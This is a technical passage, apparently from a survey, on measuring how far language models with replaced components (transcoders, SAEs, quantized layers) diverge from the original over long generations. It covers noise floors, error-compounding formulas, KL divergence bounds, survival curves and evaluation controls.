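These percentages are noise floors, the divergence that appears even when no part of the model has been replaced. If the original model and its replacement run in BF16 on different types of GPU and 90% of their texts differ, the replacement may have caused almost none of that difference. Using FP32 arithmetic for both models, with the same stored weights, lowers the floor to about 2% or less in these tests.

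Other differences between runs can look like rounding noise. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 38% of the texts differed as a result. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

### An estimate for a surrogate

A surrogate usually changes far more tokens than rounding does. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built a replacement for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using surrogates that imitate what fine-tuning changed in each of its 28 MLPs. Under forced decoding, the replacement model's top token differed from the original's at 9.2% of positions. For the same original model, Chu and colleagues found that rounding differences from a change of batch size altered 1.0% to 1.2% of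 tokens before the texts diverged. The two tests used different texts, but they suggest that the surrogates change roughly eight times as many tokens as rounding does.

If the 9.2% rate were constant and each token independent of the others, the share of greedy texts still identical after 32 tokens would be

(1 − 0.092)³² = 0.046

So about 5% of outputs would still match the original model's, and half would have diverged after about seven tokens. At a rate of 1.1%, which is the noise floor alone, 70% would still match.

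Cooper and colleagues tested a formula of this kind on rounding errors. They estimated the chance of a changed token from the measured gaps and shifts, then used it to predict the share of complete texts that would differ. In the median case, the predicted share was 1.5 times the measured share. That is fairly accurate for such a simple formula, since the measured shares ranged from 0.08% to 100%, but it suggests that the formula tends to overstate divergence.

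One reason is that some texts are harder to predict than others. Suppose the mismatch rate is 2% in half of the texts and 16.4% in the other half. The average is still 9.2%, but 26% of the texts now go 32 tokens without a mismatch, because most of the easy ones do. Variation within a text has a weaker effect in the opposite direction. If the mismatch rate in every text alternates between 0% and 18.4% from one token to the next, the share of texts that go 32 tokens without a mismatch falls from 4.6% to 3.9%.

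The rate at which pairs of texts first differ can be far from constant. In Du and colleagues' counts for TinyLlama, 4 of 100 pairs first differed at the first token, 29 in the next 50 tokens, 15 in the 50 after that, and 11 later. The other 41 were still identical after 256 tokens. If the rate had been constant, 84 pairs would have been identical after the first 51 tokens, but only 67 were. The rate probably fell because the texts with the most near-ties differed early, leaving the more predictable ones. Some answers may also have ended before 256 tokens, which would reduce the number of pairs that first differed late.

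The 9.2% figure is an average over 5 million tokens of the original model's output, including long stretches of reasoning, and the first 32 tokens of an answer may be easier or harder to predict than average. Hu and colleagues also sampled this text, whereas the estimate is for greedy decoding. Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token, and the text after it may be less predictable than greedy text.

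Forced decoding can avoid these assumptions if the fixed text is the original model's greedy output. The replacement model would have generated the same text up to the first mismatch, so the first mismatch is also where the two models' outputs diverge in free-running generation, apart from rounding differences between the two ways of running the model. A word-for-word comparison of the two models' texts also shows this position, but an average mismatch rate does not.

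## What happens after the texts part

Once their outputs differ, the two models are continuing different texts. If the original has written that the cat sat on the mat and the replacement has written that it sat on the sofa, their next sentences will probably differ too. That isn't evidence of further mistakes, because the original would also write about a sofa if it were given the replacement's text.

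To tell whether the replacement model is getting worse, a researcher has to give both models the same text. If their predictions differ no more after "sofa" than after "mat", the replacement model is only continuing a different text. They could differ more after "sofa" if unusual text makes the surrogate's local errors larger. Those errors would then make the next words more unusual, and quality would fall faster and faster.

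### New words, new results and worse results

Two different texts can give the same answer. Asked for 17 × 6, one model may write "The answer is 102" and the other "That makes 102". In the hardware tests by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, the wording changed on most maths problems, but accuracy varied little. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) allows for this by counting an output as a success if it lies within a chosen distance of a reference answer. Two programs with different variable names can then count as equally correct if they pass the same tests.

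The result can also change without getting worse. When asked for a story, the original model may write about a lighthouse keeper and the modified model about a sailor. Two samples from the original could differ just as much, so comparing against one reference story would make a harmless difference look like damage.

Quality declines only if the replacement model makes more false statements, strays from the task or starts repeating itself. Researchers have proposed several laws for how this decline grows with the length of the text. The laws differ partly because they are based on different quantities.

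### If models never repaired an error

The best-known argument predicts exponential decline. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces its most-cited form to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If every token has the same chance e of being a fatal error, the chance that a text of T tokens contains no such error is

(1 − e)^T

At an error rate of 0.1%, half of all texts have failed after about 700 tokens.

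The previous section used the same formula for the share of texts that stay identical. It works better there because two texts that have differed once can never become identical again, while a text with a mistake can still reach the right answer. Miranda points out that the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repair, and proposes testing it against a model in which a text can go off track and come back. If a text has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 10% chance of returning at each token, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it gets. The chance that it never goes off track in 1,000 tokens is only 0.004%.

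The error rate also varies between tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the many that grammar and context largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct text is roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% chance, about 40% of 1,000-token texts would be correct. The chance of a correct text would still fall exponentially with length as long as these tokens made up 9% of every text. The decline would be slower than exponential only if that percentage shrank as texts got longer. They suggest that it does, but they present their model as a synthesis of other work and haven't fitted it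 to data.

Majumdar's result from July 2026 looks like stronger support for exponential decline, because it is a theorem. It limits the probability of an acceptable text to

γ(T) × e^(−εT)

Here ε is the smallest chance, at any step, that the next token alone makes a still-acceptable text unacceptable. The factor γ(T), which is at most 1, accounts for smaller errors that gradually use up the tolerance. If ε is 0.001, at most 37% of 1,000-token texts can succeed.

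However, the proof assumes that later tokens never bring a text closer to the reference answer, and the exponential decline follows largely from this assumption. Majumdar also proves that the factor γ(T) falls no faster if a checker corrects errors along the way.

The paper also argues that code withstands errors better than poetry, because a token of code depends mostly on its neighbours. The theorem behind this claim is weak because it shows only that γ(T) falls no faster than exponentially for code, which is true of every kind of text under the paper's definitions.

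### When one mistake leads to others

Robotics researchers studied the same feedback before language models became common. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions, such as a driver's steering. A small steering mistake can take the car to the edge of the road, where the program has no examples to copy because the expert never drove there.

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the resulting damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose that in the situations an expert encounters, the program picks a different action with probability ε. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the program's extra cost over T steps is at most

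T²ε

The square arises because the program has at most a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path at some point, and a program that never returns to it can make errors on up to T steps.

Growth of this kind does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues give a formula from a 2006 example that applies, for instance, to a model that writes a row of zeros by copying its previous digit. Suppose the model flips the digit once in 1,000 steps on average. If it always receives the correct previous digit, it writes an average of 0.1 wrong digits in 100 steps. If it receives its own output, it writes 4.7 wrong digits, because after one flip it keeps copying the wrong digit. Over 200 steps it writes 17.7, nearly four times as many.

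The number of mistakes can't keep growing quadratically, because T tokens can't contain more than T mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε, and attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to recover from mistakes.

If recovery is possible, the limit is much lower. Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total harm when an expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues show that the program's errors then add at most uTε over T steps, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches. With u = 3, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 3 instead of 1,000. For a replacement model, the expert is the original model, and u is the most harm that one odd token can do if the original finishes the text.

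Later work showed that the gap between learner and expert need not grow with the square of the task's length, even without an expert to take over. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied training with log-loss, the cross-entropy loss that language models use. They proved that the learner may need no more example runs for a long task than for a short one. The proof requires that the total score for a run has a fixed range, that the learner doesn't have too many possible programs to choose from, and that one of those programs matches the expert exactly. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap didn't grow with length. Small tests of text generation mostly agreed, though Foster and colleagues call those results more nuanced.

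A surrogate usually doesn't match the original exactly, however much text it trains on. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied such learners in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). They compared distributions over whole texts using squared Hellinger distance, which, like total variation distance, is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum.

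They found cases where the best available model has a squared distance of at most ε² from the target, but next-token training produces one whose squared distance grows like ε²T until it nears the maximum. They also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid a factor that grows with T in the worst case. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but the one they analyse is impractical to compute.

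These are constructed worst cases, so typical surrogates may not behave this way. Ordinary transcoders are also trained on the squared error of a layer's output, not on next-token loss, so neither Foster's guarantee nor Rohatgi's warning applies to them directly.

### Adding up the divergence

KL divergence follows an exact rule that needs no assumption about recovery. Let P_t and Q_t be the original and replacement models' distributions for token t after the same earlier tokens. The divergence between whole texts is

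KL(P_text‖Q_text) = Σ_t E[KL(P_t‖Q_t)]

where E averages over texts that the original model writes. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It holds because a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums.

Surprisingly, the sum doesn't include the replacement model's behaviour on its own text. Its output might become useless after it writes an odd word, but this will rarely happen if the model rarely writes odd words while following the original's text.

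Pinsker's inequality turns the total into a limit on outcomes. An outcome can be anything that someone could check in the finished text, such as whether the answer is correct. Its probability under the two models can differ by at most

√(KL/2)

At 0.0001 nats per token, 1,000 tokens add up to 0.1 nats, and the square root of half that is about 0.22. If the original model solves a problem 70% of the time, the replacement must therefore solve it between 48% and 92% of the time. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 10 nats and the formula gives 2.2, or 220 percentage points, which doesn't rule out any success rate. Rohatgi and colleagues use a similar inequality, based on Hellinger distance, for any quality score between 0 and 1.

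| KL divergence per token | Largest change after 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 nats | 7 points | 22 points | 71 points |
| 0.001 nats | 22 points | 71 points | no useful limit |
| 0.01 nats | 71 points | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The limit becomes useless once the total divergence reaches 2 nats. Mao and colleagues' transcoders had divergences of 0.0004 to 0.0026 nats on short, rigid prompts. If every token in a long text had a divergence in that range, the total would reach 2 nats after about 5,000 tokens at the low end and 770 at the high end. The smallest loss increase in Delisle and Tan's tests of single SAEs was 0.08 nats. A KL divergence of that size at every token would bring the total to 2 nats in 25 tokens.

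Outcomes can stay similar even when almost every text differs. Suppose that at each of 1,000 tokens the original model chooses between two words with equal probability, while the modified model chooses them with probabilities of 50.7% and 49.3%. The divergence is about 0.0001 nats per token. If the two models' random draws are linked token by token, as described in the previous section, fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of texts will be identical, but the probability of any outcome will change by no more than 22 percentage points.

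A large total doesn't prove that quality has declined, either. Suppose the original picks "big" and "large" equally often, and the replacement picks "big" 60% of the time. Each choice adds 0.02 nats, so 1,000 such choices add 20 nats without changing what the text means.

The rule applies only when both models sample from the distributions in the formula. It doesn't apply under greedy decoding, where a tiny divergence can change the whole text if two tokens are nearly tied. The divergence must also be measured on text that the original model wrote, since it may be higher or lower on text that people wrote.

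### Fluent text after a bad start

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, but when they generate text, they predict from their own earlier output. Exposure bias is the harm this mismatch may cause. Many researchers used to believe it made text steadily worse as generation went on.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this belief on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. They gave the model the opening of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from either the real article or the model, and compared the quality of the continuations. Real text improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most. Human raters scored the continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and 3% higher for consistency with the preceding text. Neither gap clearly grew with the length of the preceding text.

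The model also recovered from much worse openings. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real text, the model's continuations scored worse than those of unshuffled text, which scored 6% to 10% higher. But as the model wrote more, the quality of its new text moved back towards normal. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from accumulating.

The experiment is better evidence that fluency recovers than that accuracy does. One of the automatic scores, BLEU, counts short word sequences that also occur in real text, so a false sentence can score well. In one sample, the model wrote that the air force officer Frank Headlam flew jets and Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The sentence is fluent but very unlikely to be true. The model was also small by current standards, and the texts were short.

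### Wrong answers after wrong answers

Tasks with exact answers give less reassuring results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

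Long runs would fail even if the error rate stayed constant. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell from turn to turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong, then tested the model at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when every answer in the history was correct, which shows that length has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a history full of wrong sums makes more wrong sums likely.

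Larger models did better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show this drop even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history helped models that don't reason.

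In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (July 2026), Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv found a similar pattern across more than 50 models. They used six tasks with one correct answer each, such as multiplying matrices, and scored every small unit of the output. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later units were correct only about half the time.

That figure is a correlation, and a difficult problem can cause both early and late mistakes even if the early ones have no effect on the late ones. The scoring may also exaggerate the pattern, because it compares units by position. If a model leaves out one entry, every later entry moves up a place and can count as wrong. Amit and colleagues found that a more flexible comparison changed the results on some tasks.

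The controlled experiment by Amit and colleagues is more convincing, although it covers only one task. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G, so no answer depended on an earlier one. The researchers changed some of the model's earlier answers and had it rewrite a later letter. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter, and correcting errors raised it by a smaller amount. The share of correct answers in the whole text mattered about twice as much as the share among the last ten.

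This contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't show that errors grow without limit. Mistakes make further mistakes more likely in these tasks, and reasoning can remove the effect in at least some models.

### When length alone lowers accuracy

A falling score over a long text doesn't prove that earlier mistakes are causing later ones. In *LongProc*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on tasks that required about 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens of output. As the required output grew, GPT-4o's average score fell from 94.8 to 83.4 to 38.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 89.2 to 79.4 to 54.0. Both models date from 2024, so we can learn little about current models from these scores, but the experiment helps to identify why scores fall.

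Ye and colleagues divided the correct output for two of the longest tasks into four parts. Before testing a model on one part, they gave it the correct text of all the earlier parts. The models still did worse on later parts, so mistakes in earlier parts can't explain the decline.

One of the tasks also shows that the exponential formula can be too optimistic. The model had to list every city on a route, and a single error counted as failure. GPT-4o succeeded on 98% of routes that took about 500 tokens to write. At a constant error rate, it should have succeeded on 92% of routes that took 2,000 tokens and 79% of those that took 5,800, but it succeeded on 77% and 34% respectively. The longer routes also came with longer lists of connections to search, from about 1,200 tokens up to 12,000, so output length wasn't the only thing that made them harder.

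Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, offer a different formula for long, repetitive tasks. They suggest that small errors in attention add up over the context, and that the model gives a wrong answer when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the error can point. If there are two directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

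1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, the new formula gives an accuracy of 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. An exponential curve that also passes through 63% at length 100 would give 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The new formula therefore describes a model that stays reliable for some time and then gets worse quickly. On very long tasks, the model's accuracy declines more slowly than the exponential curve.

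Raju and Netrapalli tested it in January 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while a formula that assumes errors are independent did not. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It fitted again when the prompt specified a single method.

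A good fit doesn't confirm the explanation. Raju and Netrapalli assumed that errors in attention reinforce one another, but a version of the formula in which the errors partly cancel fitted about as well. A formula with two adjustable parameters can also fit data more easily than one with a single error rate.

The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a counter that rose by one at each step, and it stayed accurate. Models failed to maintain Sinha and colleagues' running total, which required a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that longer input alone lowers performance, even when the extra text is only whitespace.

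### From a model's own mistakes to a swapped component

The experiments on running totals, DNA letters, city routes and arithmetic all used unmodified models. Their error rates measure the models' own mistakes, so they don't show how quickly a surrogate would damage a text.

Flawed or long text probably affects a replacement model much as it affects the original, because the replacement keeps most of the original's components and reads its context in the same way. If a surrogate causes one wrong sum, that error may make another more likely, as it would in the original model. A replacement model should therefore lose some accuracy over a long text even if the surrogate's local error never grows. A fair test compares this loss with the original model's loss over the same length.

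Recovery may be harder for a replacement model. He et al. damaged the text but left the model intact, so nothing new disturbed it while it recovered. A surrogate adds an error at every token. In the simple model of texts that go off track and return, a surrogate could both raise the rate of leaving and lower the rate of returning, for example if it weakens a layer that helps the model detect mistakes. If the rate of leaving rose from 1% to 2% and the rate of returning fell from 10% to 5%, the share of time on track would drop from 91% to 71% and stay there.

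He and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to a swap. They treated a 16-layer model as the original and trained a 4-layer model on text it had generated. Since they could compute both models' predictions, they could measure directly whether the 4-layer model got worse at imitating the original on its own text. The total variation distance between the two models' predictions was at most 1% greater after text by the 4-layer model than after text by the 16-layer model, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 1% to 3% greater. Neither increase tended to grow as the text got longer. On shuffled text, however, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was almost 90% greater.

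The small model imitated the large one poorly, with a loss about 1.25 nats higher on real Wikipedia text. This large initial error was evidently not enough to make the error grow out of control. But the two models' predictions already differed a lot on the large model's text, which left less room for the difference to grow. The small model had also trained on whole texts, while most surrogates train on one layer's activations. The test covered only about 100 tokens. Some surrogates stay coherent for thousands of tokens, but that depends on how researchers train them.

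## How to measure divergence over long generations

The most direct way to measure how far a replacement model diverges from the original is to have both generate text from the same prompts and see how long their outputs stay identical. Oldfield and colleagues ran this kind of test on their surrogate, the Mixture of Decoders (MxD).

### A test over 32 tokens

The experiments replaced one MLP in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) or Pythia-410M with an MxD, a transcoder, a skip transcoder (a transcoder with an added linear path, like Paulo and Belrose's) or an SAE on the MLP's output.

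Oldfield and colleagues used the first four words of 512 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, as prompts. Each model generated 32 tokens per prompt. The researchers measured the share of texts that were still identical to the original model's after each token. Plotting that share against the number of tokens gives a survival curve.

In both models, MxDs matched the original's text far more often than the other surrogates did. The paper also prints the start of the first eight texts for each model, up to about a dozen words past the prompt. In these excerpts, the MxD text is identical to the original in 11 of the 16 cases, the transcoder text in 3, the skip transcoder text in 2 and the SAE text in none. Sixteen texts are too few to rank the three surrogates other than MxDs, but the SAE's result is striking because its input is the vector it has to reproduce.

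For one prompt, "British Columbia takes in", the original Pythia and the version with an MxD both generated "$1.5 billion from the sale of its oil and gas reserves". The version with a transcoder generated "the world".

Some mismatches are milder. In one GPT-2 text, a court orders the Department of Justice to pay $1.5 million to "a group". With the SAE in place, the model wrote the same sentence up to "a", then wrote "former" instead of "group". The survival curve counts both kinds of mismatch as divergence.

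With 512 texts, a share of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/512), or about 2 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to reveal big differences between surrogates. However, the test covers only small models with a single replaced layer, and its prompts come from the same collection that the surrogates trained on. It also compares only wording, and 32 tokens are too few to show whether errors build up in the model's memory.

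### Reconstruction error

The cheapest measure needs no generated text. If y is the original component's output and ŷ the surrogate's output on the same input, the normalized squared error is

‖ŷ − y‖² / ‖y‖²

A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that outputs only zeros scores 1. The single-layer tests described earlier showed that this score is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions change.

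Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, built a system in which an AI agent searches for the best way to quantize a model. To choose a quick measure to guide the search, they tested two on 44 pairs of quantized models, checking how often each ranked a pair in the same order as accuracy on maths, science, coding and instruction-following tests. The error in individual layers did so for 73% of pairs and KL divergence from the original model's predictions for 82%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between the two measures is only four pairs, so it is weak evidence that KL divergence is better.

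Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *TinyCeNN-LM*, provide a clearer case of disagreement. They replaced attention layers one at a time with a cheaper layer that attends only to the last 32 tokens and keeps a compact summary of everything earlier. They accepted a replacement only if it met four limits:

- a normalized squared error of at most 0.15
- a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original layer's output
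- at most 0.015 nats of loss added by this layer
- at most 0.05 nats added by all replaced layers together

| Model | Layer | Normalized squared error | Cosine similarity | Loss added by this layer (nats) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0 | 0.007 | 0.997 | 0.0024 | yes |
| SmolLM2-135M | 1 | 0.011 | 0.996 | 0.0097 | yes |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2 | 0.086 | 0.959 | 0.0000 | yes |
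| SmolLM2-135M | 3 | 0.227 | 0.895 | 0.0028 | no |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3 | 0.062 | 0.975 | −0.0033 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7 | 0.039 | 0.971 | 0.0133 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11 | 0.104 | 0.941 | 0.0107 | yes |

In SmolLM2, replacing layer 3 produced an error 21 times as large as replacing layer 1 did, but added less than a third as much loss. A rule based on loss alone would have accepted the layer 3 replacement. In Qwen, the replacement with the smallest error added the most loss.

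The training method may explain part of this. The new layers were trained on next-token loss as well as on imitating the old layer, so they could learn to predict the text well while behaving differently from the old layer. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that they haven't shown layer 3 would have done any harm. To find out, someone would have to keep the rejected layer and test the model on long texts, retrieval and reasoning.

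### Loss on text that people wrote

Many papers report added loss as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. An extra 0.1 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 11%. The average rise can be small even when the approximation does serious damage.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations entering every linear layer of four small models to four bits, using several settings. They asked the models factual questions without giving them any text to consult. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings from the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more accuracy.

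Perplexity was less informative about the size of the loss. At the best settings for most models, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10% to 23% of its original value. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since a 10% rise in perplexity needn't reduce accuracy by 10%. A comparison at nearly equal perplexity is more convincing. In Llama-3.2-3B, rounding raised perplexity from 7.81 to 8.84, and random noise of the same overall size raised it to 8.94. Of the 777 questions that the original model answered correctly, the rounded model got 227 wrong and the noisy one got 506 wrong.

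The lost facts were mostly obscure. In three of the four models, the best setting lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other models gave, but only 6% to 9% of those that all of them gave. Ordinary text seldom depends on such facts, so losing them hardly affects perplexity.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging the loss over a string can completely hide a mistake. Under fairly general conditions, if a model that has to copy strings of zeros and ones copies one endless string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. In the paper's experiments, the confident case was a row of zeros, and the other string was the same row ending in a one. If a model gives that final one a probability of 0.001, its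 loss there is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 nats to the average over 1,000 bits.

They also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability. If it is right 70% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.7, its loss is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

A model that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.93, because the loss on each mistake is so large. A surrogate that makes the model overconfident can therefore raise the loss without changing any of its top tokens.

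### KL divergence on the original's text

Changes in a model's predictions can cancel out in average loss, but not in KL divergence. Engineers often measure KL divergence on encyclopedia text, such as the Wikipedia articles used in the standard test in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) reports KL divergence from this test at 147,900 positions, alongside top-token agreement and perplexity. However, the chain rule for KL divergence requires text that the original model wrote.

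For QDA, Li and colleagues used long passages of reasoning by the original model. Storing its full distribution at every position would have taken up to 0.56 terabytes per model, so they kept the 128 most probable tokens and merged the rest into one. Merging can only lower the measured divergence or leave it unchanged. For example, if P is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and Q is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the divergence is 0.029 nats, but it falls to zero when the last two tokens are merged. With 128 tokens kept, the estimates were at most 0.4% too low on the nine models checked. Scoring a model this way took minutes, while testing its accuracy took 23 to 86 hours of GPU time.

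Among quantized models that are close to the original, a lower KL divergence doesn't reliably mean a higher test score. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantized versions of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average test score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

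They explain this by counting the answers that change. If a test has N problems, the new model's score is

original score + (newly right − newly wrong)/N

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers change. The score stays the same if 30 get better and 30 get worse, but falls by 2 points if 20 get better and 40 get worse. Among the Qwen versions closest to the original, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed answers, but almost no correlation with the share of those answers that improved.

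Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation below it would not be significant, which makes the zero correlation less surprising. When they instead included every version with at least 99% of the original's score, they found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But restricting scores to a narrow range weakens almost any correlation. So KL divergence may still carry some information about the best versions, but it reliably identifies only the badly damaged ones.

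Low-precision arithmetic creates another problem for models close to the original. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard software function was least reliable for these models. Computing the divergence from the logits at 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

The same forced-decoding run can also show how often the top token changes. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compressed Qwen3-8B that scored 99% on a measure of overlap between its probabilities and the original's. The compressed model's top token differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions (1.9%) in 15 greedy responses by the original. If that rate were constant, half of all texts would diverge within about 36 tokens.

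### KL divergence on the replacement model's text

A researcher can also compare the divergence on text generated by the replacement model with the divergence on text generated by the original, as He and colleagues did with their 4-layer imitator. If the gap widens as the text gets longer, earlier errors are probably causing further ones.

This measure fails when a model gets stuck in a loop. If the replacement model writes "the cat sat, the cat sat" over and over, the original model, given that text, also predicts another "the cat sat", so the divergence falls towards zero.

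Scoring the replacement's text by the original model's loss, without comparing predictions, is even riskier. Averaged over texts from Q, that loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the replacement model, a measure of how varied its text is. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), which deals with language models of a different type, points out that such a score can't tell realistic text from a model that has collapsed into a few phrases, because it measures only the sum. Low variety lowers the total just as a low divergence does. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that a repetitive loop gets a perplexity of about 1.7, which would be superb for normal text. A count of repeated phrases catches this failure easily.

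### First divergence

*Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) introduced two measures for compressed models: the position of the first token that differs, and the share of tokens that differ. Both can detect slight damage before it appears in perplexity. They don't measure how serious a difference is, as the two continuations by GPT-2 and Pythia show.

A survival curve is better than an average position, because some pairs never diverge before the texts end. A text that ends after 200 tokens without a difference gives no information about token 300. The usual solution is to calculate, for each position t, the share h(t) of pairs that diverge there, counting only pairs that are still identical and still running. The curve is then

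S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

Suppose 100 pairs are still identical and running just before token 201, and two of them diverge at that token. The curve falls by 2% there. If five other pairs then end while still identical, they drop out of later counts but don't lower the curve.

### Accuracy and length

Task accuracy is the measure most users care about, but it is noisy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their converted Qwen models on 200 questions. The models scored 28.5%, 30.5% and 32.0%, compared with 30.0% for the original. The standard error of each score is about 3 points, so the test could detect only a severe loss of ability.

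Answer length can reveal failures that averages miss. During one QDA search, the agent lowered a model's KL divergence by 30% by calibrating it on text the original model had written. When this model then wrote full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. If both models were equally likely to hit the limit, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Most of the 12 were coding answers stuck in a loop of debugging steps. Li and colleagues don't give the count for the model before the new calibration, so the calibration may not have caused the loops, but they occurred despite the lower divergence.

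Forced decoding on the original model's text could easily miss such a failure. The original rarely loops, so its text seldom puts the quantized model in that situation.

### Controls

One baseline is the noise floor, which was very high in the 16-bit rounding studies described earlier. It also varies by task. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs that run the same model and found that texts diverged much earlier on difficult tests, such as the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. A researcher should therefore measure the noise floor on the same prompts used to test the surrogate.

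Sampled texts require a different baseline, since two samples from the original model also differ. *TempQuant* (2026) split the original's samples for each question into halves and compared them. It then compared each quantized model's samples with the original's on four statistics: overlap in wording, similarity among a model's own answers, repeated four-word phrases, and the share of answers that hit the length limit. Every quantized model's samples differed more from the original's than the two halves differed from each other.

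A third control is a random error of equal size, as in Gurnee's test of SAEs. The choice of random error can change the result. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested two kinds: Gaussian noise, and the real rounding error with the sign of each entry flipped at random. When they rounded the residual stream at one layer to three bits, models kept only 0.1% of their accuracy at copying repeated patterns, compared with 68% with Gaussian noise and 70% with random signs. The real error did so much damage because rounding set many small values to zero at once.

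In the Llama test with factual questions, the activations were first rotated, which spreads out extreme values so that rounding deletes less. The model then lost 227 answers with the real error, 242 with the random-sign version, and 506 with Gaussian noise. So Gaussian noise can do much less damage than the real error or much more. Random signs are a better default because they preserve the size of every entry and change only the pattern. They don't preserve the correlations between entries that real activations have, so it is worth adding realistic noise of the kind Lee and Heimersheim used.

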